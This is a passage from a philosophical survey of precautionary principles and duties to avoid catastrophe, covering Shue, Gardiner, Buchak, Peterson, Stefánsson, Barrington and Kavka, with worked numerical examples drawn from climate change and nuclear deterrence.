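The political philosopher Henry Shue first reached a similar rule without starting from Rawls. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015) he restates three conditions that he had published five years earlier. When all of them hold, people must act promptly and robustly, and may ignore any further questions about probability:

1. The possible losses are massive.
2. The losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can give a precise probability, because scientists understand well how they would come about and the conditions for that mechanism are accumulating.
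3. The costs of prevention are not excessive.

Shue's second condition, "threshold likelihood", takes the place of a numerical probability. A woman who smells gas in her kitchen doesn't know the probability of an explosion, but her fear meets the condition because she knows how gas explodes and can tell that the smell is getting stronger. Her neighbour's belief that the kitchen is cursed doesn't meet it, because the neighbour can't describe any mechanism.

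The condition that the mechanism be well understood may be too strict for new dangers. Regulators often disregarded early warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and they could use this condition to excuse the same delay. Shue can answer that his three conditions are jointly sufficient, so people may have a duty to act even when one of them fails. But people would then need another rule for those cases.

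Shue argues for ignoring further questions of probability because an unknown probability need not be small. If the losses would be terrible enough, the only acceptable probability is as close to zero as we can get it without inordinate cost. We should therefore keep reducing the danger until the next reduction would cost too much, or until we find compelling evidence that the danger was slight all along.

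Shue adds that waiting for better figures can be dangerous. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not consider the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet likely this century. He cites studies from 2014 which found that a collapse had already begun, could not be stopped, and would probably take another two or three centuries. If they are right, the last chance to prevent it passed before most people knew there was one. Later research may revise this finding, but the last chance to prevent a disaster can still come long before the disaster itself.

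Shue (2018), in *Mitigation gambles*, also objects to postponing emissions cuts in the hope of removing carbon dioxide from the air later, because the climate may pass points of no return in the meantime. *Mitigation gambles* describes this as a bet in which people alive now collect the relatively minor winnings, while future people bear all the losses and have no say. In Rawls's case, everyone chooses for herself. If the argument from consent is sound, this difference strengthens the case for caution.

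Under both Gardiner's and Shue's rules, whether precaution is required depends partly on its cost, so neither rule can support a duty to avoid catastrophe "whatever the practical costs". Shue explicitly limits what anyone can demand, because he thinks everyone has a few basic rights that hold however much is at stake for others. A swimmer, for example, need not go on rescuing children until she drowns. The rules don't refute an absolute duty either, because they leave open what people owe when prevention is very expensive.

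Lauren Hartzell Nichols, who co-wrote the paper with Turner as Lauren Hartzell, thinks it is a mistake to include cost in the principle. She would first establish that people ought to take precautions, then consider the cost when deciding how to take them. Shue replies that her principle gives only a provisional duty, one that other considerations may outweigh, whereas he wants conditions under which action is definitely required. The disagreement affects how we describe the duty more than how much it demands, since her view also requires someone to consider the cost eventually.

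### The criticism from Bochum

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, think these rules have led climate ethics into a dead end. They concentrate on Shue's 2018 paper, which adapts Rawls's conditions to the choice between ambitious and unambitious cuts in emissions. Rawls could stipulate one chooser and two well-defined options because he was describing a thought experiment, but governments can't do this.

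There is no single decision-maker. If elected politicians push through unpopular measures, voters may replace them with a government that does nothing about the climate. If one country taxes its polluters, they may move to another. If a poor country can't rely on rich ones to cut their emissions, its safest course may be to get richer quickly by burning coal, so that it can afford to adapt. Steigleder and colleagues consider that a responsible choice for one such country, although it would be catastrophic if they all made it.

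The options are also unclear, because nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system for the whole world would look like. Making materials such as steel, cement, plastics and ammonia causes 31% of greenhouse gas emissions, more than the 27% from generating electricity. In 2018 and 2019, China produced nearly as much cement as the United States did in the entire twentieth century. Wind and solar power are intermittent and need far more land than fossil fuels for the same output. We therefore lack some of the means to achieve "ambitious mitigation".

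Finally, the remedies have their own dangers. Much of the world's food depends on fertiliser made with natural gas. If governments abandon fossil fuels before they have substitutes, they could cause hunger and keep billions of people poor. Steigleder and colleagues argue that a rule which allows almost no delay in fighting one catastrophe can push people into another. They also doubt that our ignorance is as complete as Rawls's conditions require. If an ice sheet takes several centuries to melt, a richer society may have time to adjust. They grant that a precautionary principle gives powerful reasons to act against climate change, but deny that it can replace a detailed comparison of risks.

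### A reply on Shue's behalf

Shue could accept many of these facts and keep his conditions. Each government still has to do what it can, even without a single decision-maker. Shue imagines two drowning children and two adults, each of whom could save one. If one adult walks away, the other ought to save both, provided she can do so safely. Doing double the work is unfair to her, but the children aren't to blame for that. This reply doesn't cover every case, because when a polluting factory simply moves abroad, the country that drove it out has made a sacrifice without saving anyone.

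Shue's rule also doesn't require a complete plan or a choice between two fixed options. It tells people to keep going until the next step costs too much, and they can take the first steps without knowing the last. Shue also has an argument about where to start. Suppose a man hits people under various combinations of circumstances, but only if they call him fat. You can avoid being hit by not mentioning his weight, without having to study his moods. Shue argues that carbon emissions play the same part in several possible disasters, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the thawing of the Siberian permafrost, so cutting them reduces all of these dangers even if nobody knows which is closest.

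This is a good argument about what to cut, but the comparison makes cutting emissions look easier than it is. Keeping quiet about someone's weight requires no sacrifice, whereas fossil fuels currently help to feed people. Shue therefore also needs evidence about cost, and he has some. Analysts at the bank Citigroup concluded in 2015 that the extra costs of a low-carbon path were limited and would ultimately lead to savings. Shue also noted in 2018 that clean energy was rapidly becoming competitive on price in developing countries such as India. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* questions whether cutting emissions leaves people alive now worse off overall, since many of them would benefit from avoiding climate collapse.

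The dangers of the remedy are harder to deal with. Shue can count them as costs, so that a phase-out fast enough to cause famine would fail his third condition. But then someone has to compare the risk of famine with the risk from the ice, which is the kind of weighing Steigleder and colleagues ask for. Shue concedes that he has more to say about when costs become "inordinate". He points out that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If we cut emissions and this turns out not to have been the last opportunity, we have done more for future people than we owed them, whereas if we do nothing and it was, they can never undo the damage. He adds that the measures must not be misguided or counterproductive. With that proviso, the argument is convincing for measures that are cheap or useful anyway, but it can't settle how fast a poor country should close its coal plants.

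### The three prices under Gardiner's test

As it stands, the running example fails Gardiner's test at any price. The citizens know the probability, and the programme only halves it, so maximin gives them no reason to buy it. To test the prices, suppose instead that the 2% is a guess nobody can defend, that the threat is credible, and that the programme would eliminate it. Suppose also that the country is very rich, with an annual output of $100,000 per person, and spreads the cost over ten years.

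| Price a head | Cost a head each year | Share of output | Do people care little about the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $500 | 0.5% | Yes |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | 5% | Doubtful |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | 50% | No, except on Aldred's reading |

At $5,000 all the conditions hold, and the country must buy the programme. At $50,000 the yearly cost is two and a half times the share of output that Gardiner had in mind for climate change, although it ends after a decade. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a small loss. At $500,000 the country would give up half of everything it produces, which is clearly not a small loss.

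On Aldred's reading, the rule might still require the country to pay. Paying half of its $100,000 per person would leave $50,000, which is an acceptable income if the government shares it out fairly and keeps the hospitals open. If the country produced only $55,000 per person, paying the same $50,000 would leave $5,000, and the guaranteed minimum would itself be close to a disaster. So even the most demanding version of the rule has a limit, which depends on how much people have left rather than how much they pay.

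Shue's rule is easier to apply to the original programme, because under it a reduction in danger has value even when some danger remains. It would require the country to pay $5,000. It might well require $50,000, since he reminds readers that earlier generations lived through world wars and the Great Depression. He would probably regard half of national output as excessive, though this is a guess because he doesn't define "inordinate".

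In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) lets people keep the known 2% and still be cautious by giving worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In one of her illustrations, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome. Without the programme, the country has a 98% chance of escaping the disaster. The square of 0.98 is 0.9604, which leaves a weight of 0.0396 on the disaster, almost double its probability. With the programme, the weight falls to 0.0199. On the money scale used before, that reduction is worth $98,500 a head instead of $50,000.

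Buchak thinks that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She concludes that we should accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. But to justify $500,000 in the running example, the citizens would have to raise the probabilities to about the twelfth power. Anyone that cautious would treat an even chance of a good outcome as about one in four thousand, which doesn't seem reasonable.

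### Signs of misuse

Steigleder and colleagues give an example of this kind of reasoning going badly wrong. In one climate model, a greenhouse gas level of 560 parts per million, often associated with the goal of staying below 2°C, could warm the Earth by 11°C. Because of this risk, the philosopher Eugen Pissarskoi proposed returning to the pre-industrial level of 280. He knew that the forests, energy crops and machines needed might use so much land and water that people would fight over food, perhaps with nuclear weapons. He preferred that danger because he thought people can control social events better than natural ones. Steigleder and colleagues reply that one extreme model doesn't verify anything, that returning to 280 may not be possible, and that a spreading war may be harder to control than a rise in temperature.

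His proposal has several features that should make people suspicious of any argument from catastrophe, and the conditions themselves suggest others:

- The only evidence for the threat is that nobody has ruled it out, or it comes from a single model that disagrees with the rest.
- Someone calls the probability unknown when there is good evidence that it is low, or treats an unknown probability as a high one.
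- People describe the dangers of doing nothing in detail and hardly mention the dangers of the remedy.
- Nobody puts a figure on the cost, or the people who call it tolerable won't be paying it. Shue, to his credit, insists that society must look after the coal miners who lose their jobs.
- The plan depends on what "we" must do, but no existing government or group of governments could carry it out.
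- The first suggestion is a ban, although a cheaper measure would protect people just as well.
- Supporters defend a programme by pointing to the worst case, and the worst case would still be possible after they had paid for it.
- Opponents argue that because the cost is more than trivial, or scientists don't fully understand the mechanism, we may do nothing. Gardiner and Shue describe circumstances in which we must act, and it doesn't follow that we are free to ignore every other threat.

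## Whether a duty can hold at any cost

Gardiner's and Shue's rules for when people must act both include a limit on cost. Someone who says that we must avoid catastrophe "whatever the cost" rejects any such limit. This claim is easy to accept when a sacrifice would certainly prevent a disaster that would otherwise certainly happen, because almost any sacrifice is less terrible than the disaster. But real precautions usually only change the odds of disaster, and then "whatever the cost" can mean several different things.

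### Four readings

On one reading, "whatever the cost" means that costs never count. A government would then have no reason to prefer a $5,000 programme to a $500,000 one that protects people equally well, which hardly anyone would accept.

Strict priority is more sensible. It requires people to choose whatever makes catastrophe least likely, and to compare costs only between equally safe options. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

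The duty could also be a threshold duty, or avoiding catastrophe could be one very weighty consideration among others, so that the sacrifice required always counts but is often outweighed.

| Reading | How cost counts | The programme at $500,000 a head |
|---|---|---|
| No cost counts | Never | The country must pay |
| Strict priority | Only between equally safe options | The country must pay |
| Threshold | It ends the duty once it passes the limit | The country must pay only if the limit is higher |
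| Heavy weight | Always, against a much heavier harm | The country must pay only if the harm weighs at least ten times as much as in the ordinary calculation |

Only strict priority could plausibly make the duty hold at any cost, because a threshold or a heavy weight would still leave it with a limit.

### Strict priority and very small probabilities

Suppose a device would cut the country's chance of disaster by one in 100 million, from 2% to 1.999999%. It would save half a life on average, which at $10 million a life is worth $5 million, or five cents per person. Strict priority requires the country to give up half its output for the device if there is no cheaper way to get the same reduction. It would then have to give up most of what remained for the next device.

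If avoiding catastrophe has strict priority, costs matter only when two options are equally safe. That hardly ever happens, because nearly everything a government does changes the chance of catastrophe by some minute amount. In practice, then, strict priority is much the same as ignoring costs altogether. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, quoted in Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022), made a similar point about an absolute duty not to kill. People who had to minimise their risk of killing anyone would need to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

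A defender can answer that a ruined country could not protect itself, so giving strict priority to preventing catastrophe would still preserve the schools that train virologists and the farms that feed them. That is true, but it would preserve them only because they help prevent catastrophe. A school that taught children music would lose its budget to any device that reduced the risk.

Calling catastrophe infinitely bad doesn't help. A 2% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 1% chance of it, so the country would have no reason to pay even a dollar for the programme. Nelson, who considers nuclear disarmament assuming that a nuclear catastrophe has infinite disvalue, has to modify the objective. Disarmament is then preferable if it would make catastrophes less frequent, allowing for the chance that disarming itself causes one. This again makes a 1% chance better than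 a 2% chance, but the comparison depends on nothing else about the two policies, so it amounts to giving strict priority to avoiding catastrophe.

The obvious repair, ignoring very small probabilities, can let many small risks add up to a serious one. Suppose the country disregards any risk below 1 in 10,000, so that it can now refuse the device. If it also receives 1,000 proposals, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the disaster, all of them pass, because each risk is a tenth of the cut-off. Together they carry a risk of about 1%, which is a hundred times the cut-off and enough to undo everything the programme achieved.

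A risk can also fall below a cut-off because of how someone describes it. In one of Barrington's examples, two commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore any possibility with a chance below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he may not fire. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101. Each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires.

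### Proofs against precautionary rules

Most defenders of precaution would ignore tiny risks and accept some danger for the sake of ordinary benefits, but still forbid large increases in danger. In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that such rules are incoherent, meaning they contradict other principles any sensible decision-maker would accept. Later writers have simplified his proofs.

Peterson's first proof concerns a rule that compares options only by their chance of catastrophe. The rule rejects the option with the higher chance and treats options with equal chances as equally good. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that this conflicts with the single assumption that, other things being equal, it is better to make the worse of two outcomes less likely. Suppose plans A and B each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. Plan A has a 9% chance of killing a million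 people and a 1% chance of killing a billion, and plan B reverses these chances. The rule treats the plans as equally good, although A is plainly better. Peterson had also assumed that people can rank all their options consistently and that they never prefer an option that turns out no better whatever happens, but Stewart needs neither assumption. The proof is decisive against this rule but does little to undermine precaution, since a defender can simply stop claiming that equal chances make options equally good.

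Peterson's second proof uses a more qualified rule, which requires people to prefer the less dangerous of two options if the possible catastrophes are equally bad, their chances are not negligible, and the difference between the chances is large enough. Peterson combined this rule with the same assumptions about ranking and a new assumption that a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes can sometimes exactly balance a change in the chance of catastrophe.

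The philosopher Daniel Steel objected to the word "exactly". People who know only that there is "some evidence" of a catastrophe, and that the benefits would be "excellent" and not merely "good", can't say what would balance precisely. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, therefore assumes only that some benefit can at least make up for some increase in danger. He also assumes transitivity, which means that if Z is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as X, then Z is at least as good as X. Finally, he assumes that the danger could in principle rise far enough to trigger the rule. With invented numbers, and one percentage point as a large enough difference, the proof runs like this:

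1. Option X carries a 1% chance of catastrophe.
2. Option Y carries a 1.6% chance but makes people richer. The difference is too small for the rule to forbid Y, and the extra wealth makes Y at least as good as X.
3. Option Z carries a 2.2% chance and makes people richer again. For the same reason, Z is at least as good as Y.
4. By transitivity, Z is at least as good as X.
5. But Z is 1.2 percentage points more dangerous than X, so the rule requires people to prefer X to Z.

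Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. A defender could give up transitivity, but people who do so risk accepting one small danger after another, wishing they were back at the start, and then repeating the cycle.

Another solution is to set a ceiling on total danger and reject any option above it in favour of one below. Stefánsson shows that this rule is compatible with transitivity but, given a similar assumption about trade-offs, violates a different principle. If you prefer one option to another in every part, and the parts don't affect each other, you should prefer it as a whole. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston. Suppose that the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 and that two useful chemicals each carry a risk of 0.6 in 10,000. A regulator would approve both if she considered them one at a time, but would have to reject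 the pair if she considered them together. To apply the rule properly, she would have to consider at once every chemical that anyone will ever submit.

Stefánsson allows that defenders might accept this, since it is less obviously irrational than making choices that form a cycle. A regulator could also set a budget for risk and let each approval use up part of it. That would stop her from approving all 1,000 proposals, but she would still have to decide how much of the budget to save for useful things not yet invented.

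Stewart's version of the second proof is the shortest. Besides the rule, it assumes only that in at least one pair of options, the substantially more dangerous one is acceptable. This contradicts the rule, under which such an option is never acceptable. Stewart doesn't assume that people can compare all their options, or even that their preferences are transitive. The proof is short because it comes close to restating the disagreement over whether the rule has any exceptions. Someone who allows none doesn't contradict themselves, but they have accepted strict priority within the range where the rule applies.

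### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of Peterson's second proof but attacks its premises. One objection is that Peterson assumes people can list the possible outcomes, although precaution often matters most when they can't. The damage refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer came as a surprise, as did the human disease caused by "mad cow" disease. Stefánsson accepts that his results don't apply to complete ignorance, though he thinks we are almost never in that position. Stewart doubts that a precautionary rule can guide anyone who has no idea what might happen. Both answers seem right, but neither refutes the rule in the cases Boyer-Kassem cares about.

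Another objection is that Peterson's rule compares options only by the most likely way each could end in disaster. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leak at a nuclear plant, which a repair team can tackle in two ways. To put numbers on his example, suppose the first method has one possible fault, with a 5% chance, and the second has eight, each with a 2% chance. Any of these faults would kill the team. Peterson's rule compares 5% with 2% and recommends the second method, although it is more than three times as likely to kill the team. Stefánsson answers that the eight faults lead to the same outcome, so we should count them as one possibility with a 16% chance. Stewart's version avoids the difficulty by covering only options with exactly one catastrophic outcome, and failure in those simple cases is enough to refute a general rule.

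Boyer-Kassem's most important objection concerns trade-offs. He takes the point of precaution to be that some outcomes are so bad that even an enormous benefit can't make up for the risk of them. Anyone who believes this will reject Peterson's assumption that benefits can balance danger, and the proof depends on that assumption. This is a fair account of the logic, but it saves the rule by making it nearly absolute. According to Stefánsson, most defenders of the rule don't want that, and Steel notes that they often call absolutist readings an unfair distortion. Stefánsson's example of an acceptable trade is research on artificial intelligence, which most people support for the sake of safer roads and better diagnoses even after hearing that it might end in catastrophe.

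Stewart suggests using both kinds of reasoning, one after the other. First, people keep only the options that maximise expected value on at least one probability the evidence allows. From these, they choose the one with the highest expected value on the most pessimistic of those probabilities. Suppose the evidence allows any figure between 1% and 4% for the country's disaster, and the programme would halve it. The programme is then worth between $25,000 and $100,000 a head. At a price of $50,000, both buying and refusing pass the first step, and people then choose to buy because the programme is worth $100,000 a head at 4%. At $500,000, they discard buying at the first step because it isn't the best option on any allowed probability.

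The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, and put avoiding catastrophe before maximising expected value. Their order again requires the country to pay when the price is $500,000. Stewart's order is better for anyone who thinks a precaution should be worth its price on at least one reasonable view of the danger.

### Barrington's filter for absolute duties

People who believe in absolute duties usually accept some risk of breaking them. For example, a man who thinks nothing could justify killing still drives to work, though he might kill someone on the way. Barrington tries to explain how accepting such a risk can be consistent with an absolute duty, using a two-stage rule called Filtered Maximization.

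In the first stage, only the duty counts. Barrington gives each killing a value of −10 million, multiplies that by the probability of the killing, and excludes any act that scores below −1,000. A chance of more than 1 in 10,000 of killing one person is too high, whatever the driver would gain. If a well-maintained car has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, driving it scores −10 and passes. A third car is wired to the safety system of the world's nuclear weapons, and a crash would kill all 8 billion people. With the same one-in-a-million chance of a crash, driving it scores −80 billion and fails.

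In the second stage, the driver chooses the best remaining option, and possible deaths still count. If he can take, at no extra cost, a self-driving car with only a 1 in 10 billion chance of killing someone, he should. Someone who ignored small probabilities would see no difference between that car and the well-maintained one. Doris also can't avoid the filter by describing her two buildings separately, because the rule adds up the expected deaths before it excludes anything.

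The rule suits a duty not to kill, such as the one the citizen invokes against the virus laboratory, but it works less well for a duty to prevent disasters. If failing to save people counted like killing them, the country would face an expected 1 million deaths without the programme and 500,000 with it. Both options would fall far below the limit, so the filter would exclude both. Somebody could lower the limit until only the programme passed, but they would be choosing the number to get the answer they wanted.

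Whether an absolute duty forbids a series of acts can also depend on whether somebody considers them one at a time or together, which is Stefánsson's difficulty with the chemicals again. Suppose each of 1,000 acts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing one person. Each act scores −100 and passes, but a single licence for all of them scores −100,000 and fails. The second stage helps a little, since each act's benefits must outweigh its 100 units of harm, but the result still depends on how the acts are grouped.

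### When the cost is another disaster

So far the cost has been money or convenience, but during the Cold War many people in the West believed that the only way to avoid one disaster was to risk another. Their country might end up in a nuclear war if it kept its nuclear weapons, or under Soviet domination if it gave them up. McMahan (1986) describes how each side in the debate tried to arouse the fear behind its own position and calm the fear behind the other side's, most plainly in the argument about whether it was better to be "red" or dead.

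A duty to avoid catastrophe at any cost can guide the country's choice only once someone decides what counts as a catastrophe. If only nuclear war counts, the duty requires the country to disarm, provided that disarming makes nuclear war less likely. If domination counts too, disarming and staying armed both risk catastrophe.

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka analysed this choice from a utilitarian standpoint, which counts only how good or bad the results are for everyone. He treated it as a choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination. He thought expected value unsuitable because nobody had reliable figures for the probabilities or for how bad each disaster would be. Maximin would require disarmament simply because domination is less bad than nuclear war, even if war was very unlikely without disarmament and domination almost certain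 with it.

Kavka proposed that when people must choose between potential disasters, and can't reliably quantify the probabilities or the values, it is rational to choose the option that minimizes the chance of any disaster. He called this the disaster avoidance principle. People don't need exact figures to apply it, but they do need to know which option is more likely to end in disaster. Kavka believed that disarmament was more likely to do so than deterrence, and concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible.

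To see what the principle does, suppose that deterrence carries a 2% chance of war and disarmament a 20% chance of domination, with no other dangers. The principle favours deterrence, because 2% is less than 20%. Expected value gives an answer that depends on how much worse war would be. If domination counts as one unit of harm, the results are:

| How bad war is compared with domination | Expected harm of deterrence | Expected harm of disarmament | Better option by expected value |
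|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as bad | 0.1 | 0.2 | Deterrence |
| 10 times as bad | 0.2 | 0.2 | Neither |
| 100 times as bad | 2 | 0.2 | Disarmament |

Kavka's principle is therefore reasonable if the two disasters are fairly close in badness, but otherwise dangerous. Suppose the war would end humanity, and the chances were 19% for war and 20% for domination. The principle would still favour deterrence, at a 19% risk of extinction, just to make disaster of some kind one percentage point less likely. That seems irrational. Kavka could reply that anyone who knows the disasters are so unequal knows too much for his principle to apply. That reply protects the principle, but then we can't apply it to nuclear war until we have at least a rough idea of how much worse the war would be.

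People may not know which option is more dangerous. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* reports that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. It adds that we often don't know whether a measure such as reducing arsenals would raise or lower the risk.

The length of time also matters. If the 2% chance of war recurs every decade, the total risk is about 18% over a century and passes 20% after just over 110 years. If the 20% chance of domination arises only once, soon after disarmament, Kavka's principle favours deterrence for a government planning ten years ahead, but disarmament for one planning two centuries ahead. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan, a political scientist, compares relying on deterrence to walking across thin ice, and warns that having got this far doesn't mean the ice will hold forever. He also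 thinks the danger has changed, partly because dictators who surround themselves with yes-men now control nuclear weapons.

Sagan proposes an alternative to both deterrence as it was and disarming alone. He would keep nuclear weapons for now, threaten military forces and leaders instead of cities, use conventional weapons wherever they would work, and work in good faith toward disarmament by all nuclear states. He admits that threatening leaders creates its own risks. His proposal doesn't refute Kavka's principle, which can be applied to three options as easily as two. But it suggests that anyone who argues from a choice between two disasters should first look for another option.

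### Thresholds

Besides money and domination, the cost of preventing a catastrophe might include doing something terrible, and "whatever the cost" could then mean "by any means". According to threshold deontology, some acts, such as killing or torturing an innocent person, are wrong even if they would do more good than harm, unless the harm they would prevent is great enough. This threshold limits the duty not to kill, but when a catastrophe can be prevented only by killing, it also limits the duty to avoid catastrophe.

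In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated individual rights as strict limits on what anyone may do. He asked whether people might violate these rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but said he hoped largely to avoid answering. His leaving the question open may explain why Barrington uses him as an example of an absolutist, while Kavka lists him with philosophers who acknowledge that exceptions might be necessary.

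Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) defends a limited exception. When a great deal is at stake, we should do whatever has the best consequences, provided that the stakes are losses rather than gains, people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and there is at most a small risk of having to do something inherently evil. Even some absolutists could accept this exception because of the last condition. Kavka uses it to argue that a nation may sincerely intend to retaliate against millions of innocent people if nothing else will prevent an attack, even though carrying out the intention would be wrong. He admits that this is paradoxical and argues that a fully rational and moral person could not even form the intention.

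The legal philosopher Michael Moore went further and defended a threshold for the wrongful act itself. He argued that a person may not torture an innocent to save one or two lives, but may do so if the alternative is bad enough. This fits what many people believe. Someone who wouldn't kill one person to save five may be less sure if it would save five million.

Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objected that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Suppose it is 1,000 lives. If 999 people are in danger, nobody may kill one innocent person to save them, so they die. If one more person is endangered, the killing becomes permissible and all 1,000 can be saved. The 999 should therefore hope that somebody joins them. Neither rights nor the value of lives seems to explain why the thousandth person makes such a difference.

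Moore's defenders can reply that many useful boundaries are vague. We can't say exactly when a hill becomes a mountain, yet Everest is a mountain. This answers the complaint that nobody can give the exact number, but Alexander also asks why there should be a sudden change at all. The best reply is probably to accept that there isn't one. If killing one person counts as heavily as letting about 1,000 die, then killing one to save 999 is slightly worse than letting them die, and killing one to save 1,001 is slightly better. Very little then depends on which side of the line a case falls, but the duty not to kill has become a strong consideration to be weighed against others, rather than a rule that holds until a threshold is reached.

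A sensible limit on the cost of precaution also has to rise with the amount of protection. Suppose the country must spend up to $50,000 per person to avoid catastrophe, but no more. It would have to pay $49,999 per person for the device that cuts the risk by one in 100 million, yet could refuse to pay $50,001 for complete safety. Setting a limit that rises with protection already involves weighing cost against protection.

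### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Even if avoiding catastrophe is only one consideration among others, it may outweigh nearly all of them. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, points out that a small chance of a great disaster may be the most important consideration even for someone who simply maximises expected value. Whether it is depends on how bad the disaster would be, which requires a moral judgement.

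Someone can also add a separate weight for caution, as Buchak does. Where there are only two possible outcomes, her formula for the value of an option is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is simply p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. For the cautious person who squares probabilities, it is p². With more than two outcomes, she starts from the worst and adds each further improvement in the same way.

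Buchak thinks such caution makes a difference only in some choices. Suppose someone can take $4 for certain or toss a coin that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss is worth $5 on average, but it is worth only $2.50 to a person who squares probabilities, so she takes the $4. If she makes the same choice a thousand times, she should toss the coin every time, because she is almost certain to end up with about $5,000 instead of $4,000. Extra caution therefore matters most for choices that people face only once and in which the worst outcome is far worse than the rest. Catastrophes fit that description better than most risks that regulators deal with.

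The theory also avoids the problems with strict priority and cut-offs. Squaring can at most double the importance of a small change in probability, so the device that cuts the country's risk by one in 100 million is worth just under $10 million instead of $5 million, which is far less than half of national output. The theory also counts the risk from the 1,000 proposals, because it has no cut-off for small risks and because Buchak thinks people should evaluate whole series of choices instead of each one in isolation. Together, the proposals give the disaster a weight of almost 2%, about twice its probability.

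One objection is that the theory doesn't tell people how cautious to be. Buchak accepts this for individuals. She thinks two reasonable people can agree about all the probabilities and values and still choose differently, although she regards some attitudes to risk as too timid or too reckless. A government has to pick one attitude for everybody, and less cautious citizens will pay for precautions they would not have chosen. This is a real drawback, but a government that maximises expected value also imposes one attitude on everybody, including citizens who are more cautious.

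In Kavka's case, extra caution changes surprisingly little. With the invented chances of 2% for war and 20% for domination, squaring the chance of avoiding each outcome gives war a weight of 3.96% and domination a weight of 36%. Disarmament is then the better option once war is about nine times as bad as domination, instead of ten. Someone much more cautious would favour disarmament at an even lower ratio, and at the extreme would agree with maximin. For anyone moderately cautious, the choice depends far more on how much worse nuclear war would be than domination, a judgement Kavka hoped to do without.

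## The wager argument from self-interest

Haller meant his wager for people who don't feel bound by the duty to avoid catastrophe. One example is a citizen who has heard the moral case for the programme but still won't vote for the tax, and who also distrusts the models that predict the disaster. Haller built the wager from parts of two older arguments about religious belief.

### Pascal's bet

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal thought that we could not determine by reason whether God exists. Since we have to live either as believers or as unbelievers, he suggested treating the choice as a bet.

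| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | Infinite happiness | Some worldly pleasures lost |
| Bet against God | No infinite happiness, and perhaps damnation | Those pleasures kept |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* finds three arguments in Pascal's passage. In one, a believer loses nothing if God doesn't exist, so she does at least as well as the unbeliever either way. In another, belief may require some sacrifice, but there is an even chance that God exists, which makes the bet worth taking. The most discussed argument requires only that the chance be above zero, because an infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite.

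Haller can't argue that precaution costs nothing, because he admits that it is expensive, and a country that pays for protection against an imaginary threat is worse off. He also can't assume an even chance of doomsday, since he thinks we can't learn from science whether it is likely or unlikely. He is left with the argument that any chance of doomsday justifies precaution if the stakes are high enough.

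### Deciding without proof

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, a lecture of 1896, saw that Pascal's reasoning proves too much on its own. Suppose a man claiming to be the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, wrote to promise us infinite happiness if we acknowledged him and darkness if we didn't. His logic would be the same as Pascal's, but it would not have tempted anyone in the lecture hall. James therefore defended deciding without proof only when the choice has three features:

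- It is live, meaning that both possibilities have some pull on the person choosing. For his audience, the choice between agnosticism and Christianity was live, and the choice between theosophy and Islam was not.
- It is forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid it. You needn't choose between going out with an umbrella and going out without one, because you can stay at home.
- It is momentous, meaning that the stake is large and the opportunity won't come again. An invitation to join a polar expedition is momentous, but a chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis that fails has lost only his time.

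James held that when a choice has all three features and evidence can't settle it, our hopes and fears may properly decide it, and must. Someone who leaves the question open runs the same risk of missing the truth as someone who decides. James compared the sceptic to a man who puts off proposing because he isn't sure the woman will turn out to be an angel, and who loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

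Haller applied this to threats such as global warming and ozone depletion. He called them live options, meaning plausible possibilities that force us to make momentous decisions.

Decisions about catastrophic risks are certainly momentous, but it takes an argument to show that they are forced. James thought that scientific questions seldom are. It made no difference to most of his listeners whether they had a theory of X-rays, so he advised them to keep weighing the evidence. A citizen who distrusts climate models could say the same about them, but she has to decide whether her country should go on burning coal while scientists test them. If the damage builds up in the meantime, waiting is also a choice. If waiting five years for more research would do very little harm, the country has a third option, and the choice isn't forced yet.

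Liveness is a bigger problem for the argument. James insisted that it is a relation between an idea and a particular person, measured by the person's willingness to act. If the citizen wouldn't spend a cent on the threat, it is dead for her, and on his account no wager can make it live. So the argument can persuade someone who feels no obligation to anyone else but thinks the disaster might happen, though not someone who thinks it is a fantasy. Haller could count a threat as live if informed people find it plausible, which would be a better test for public policy, but James's permission to decide was for people who already felt drawn to both sides.

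### The argument in steps

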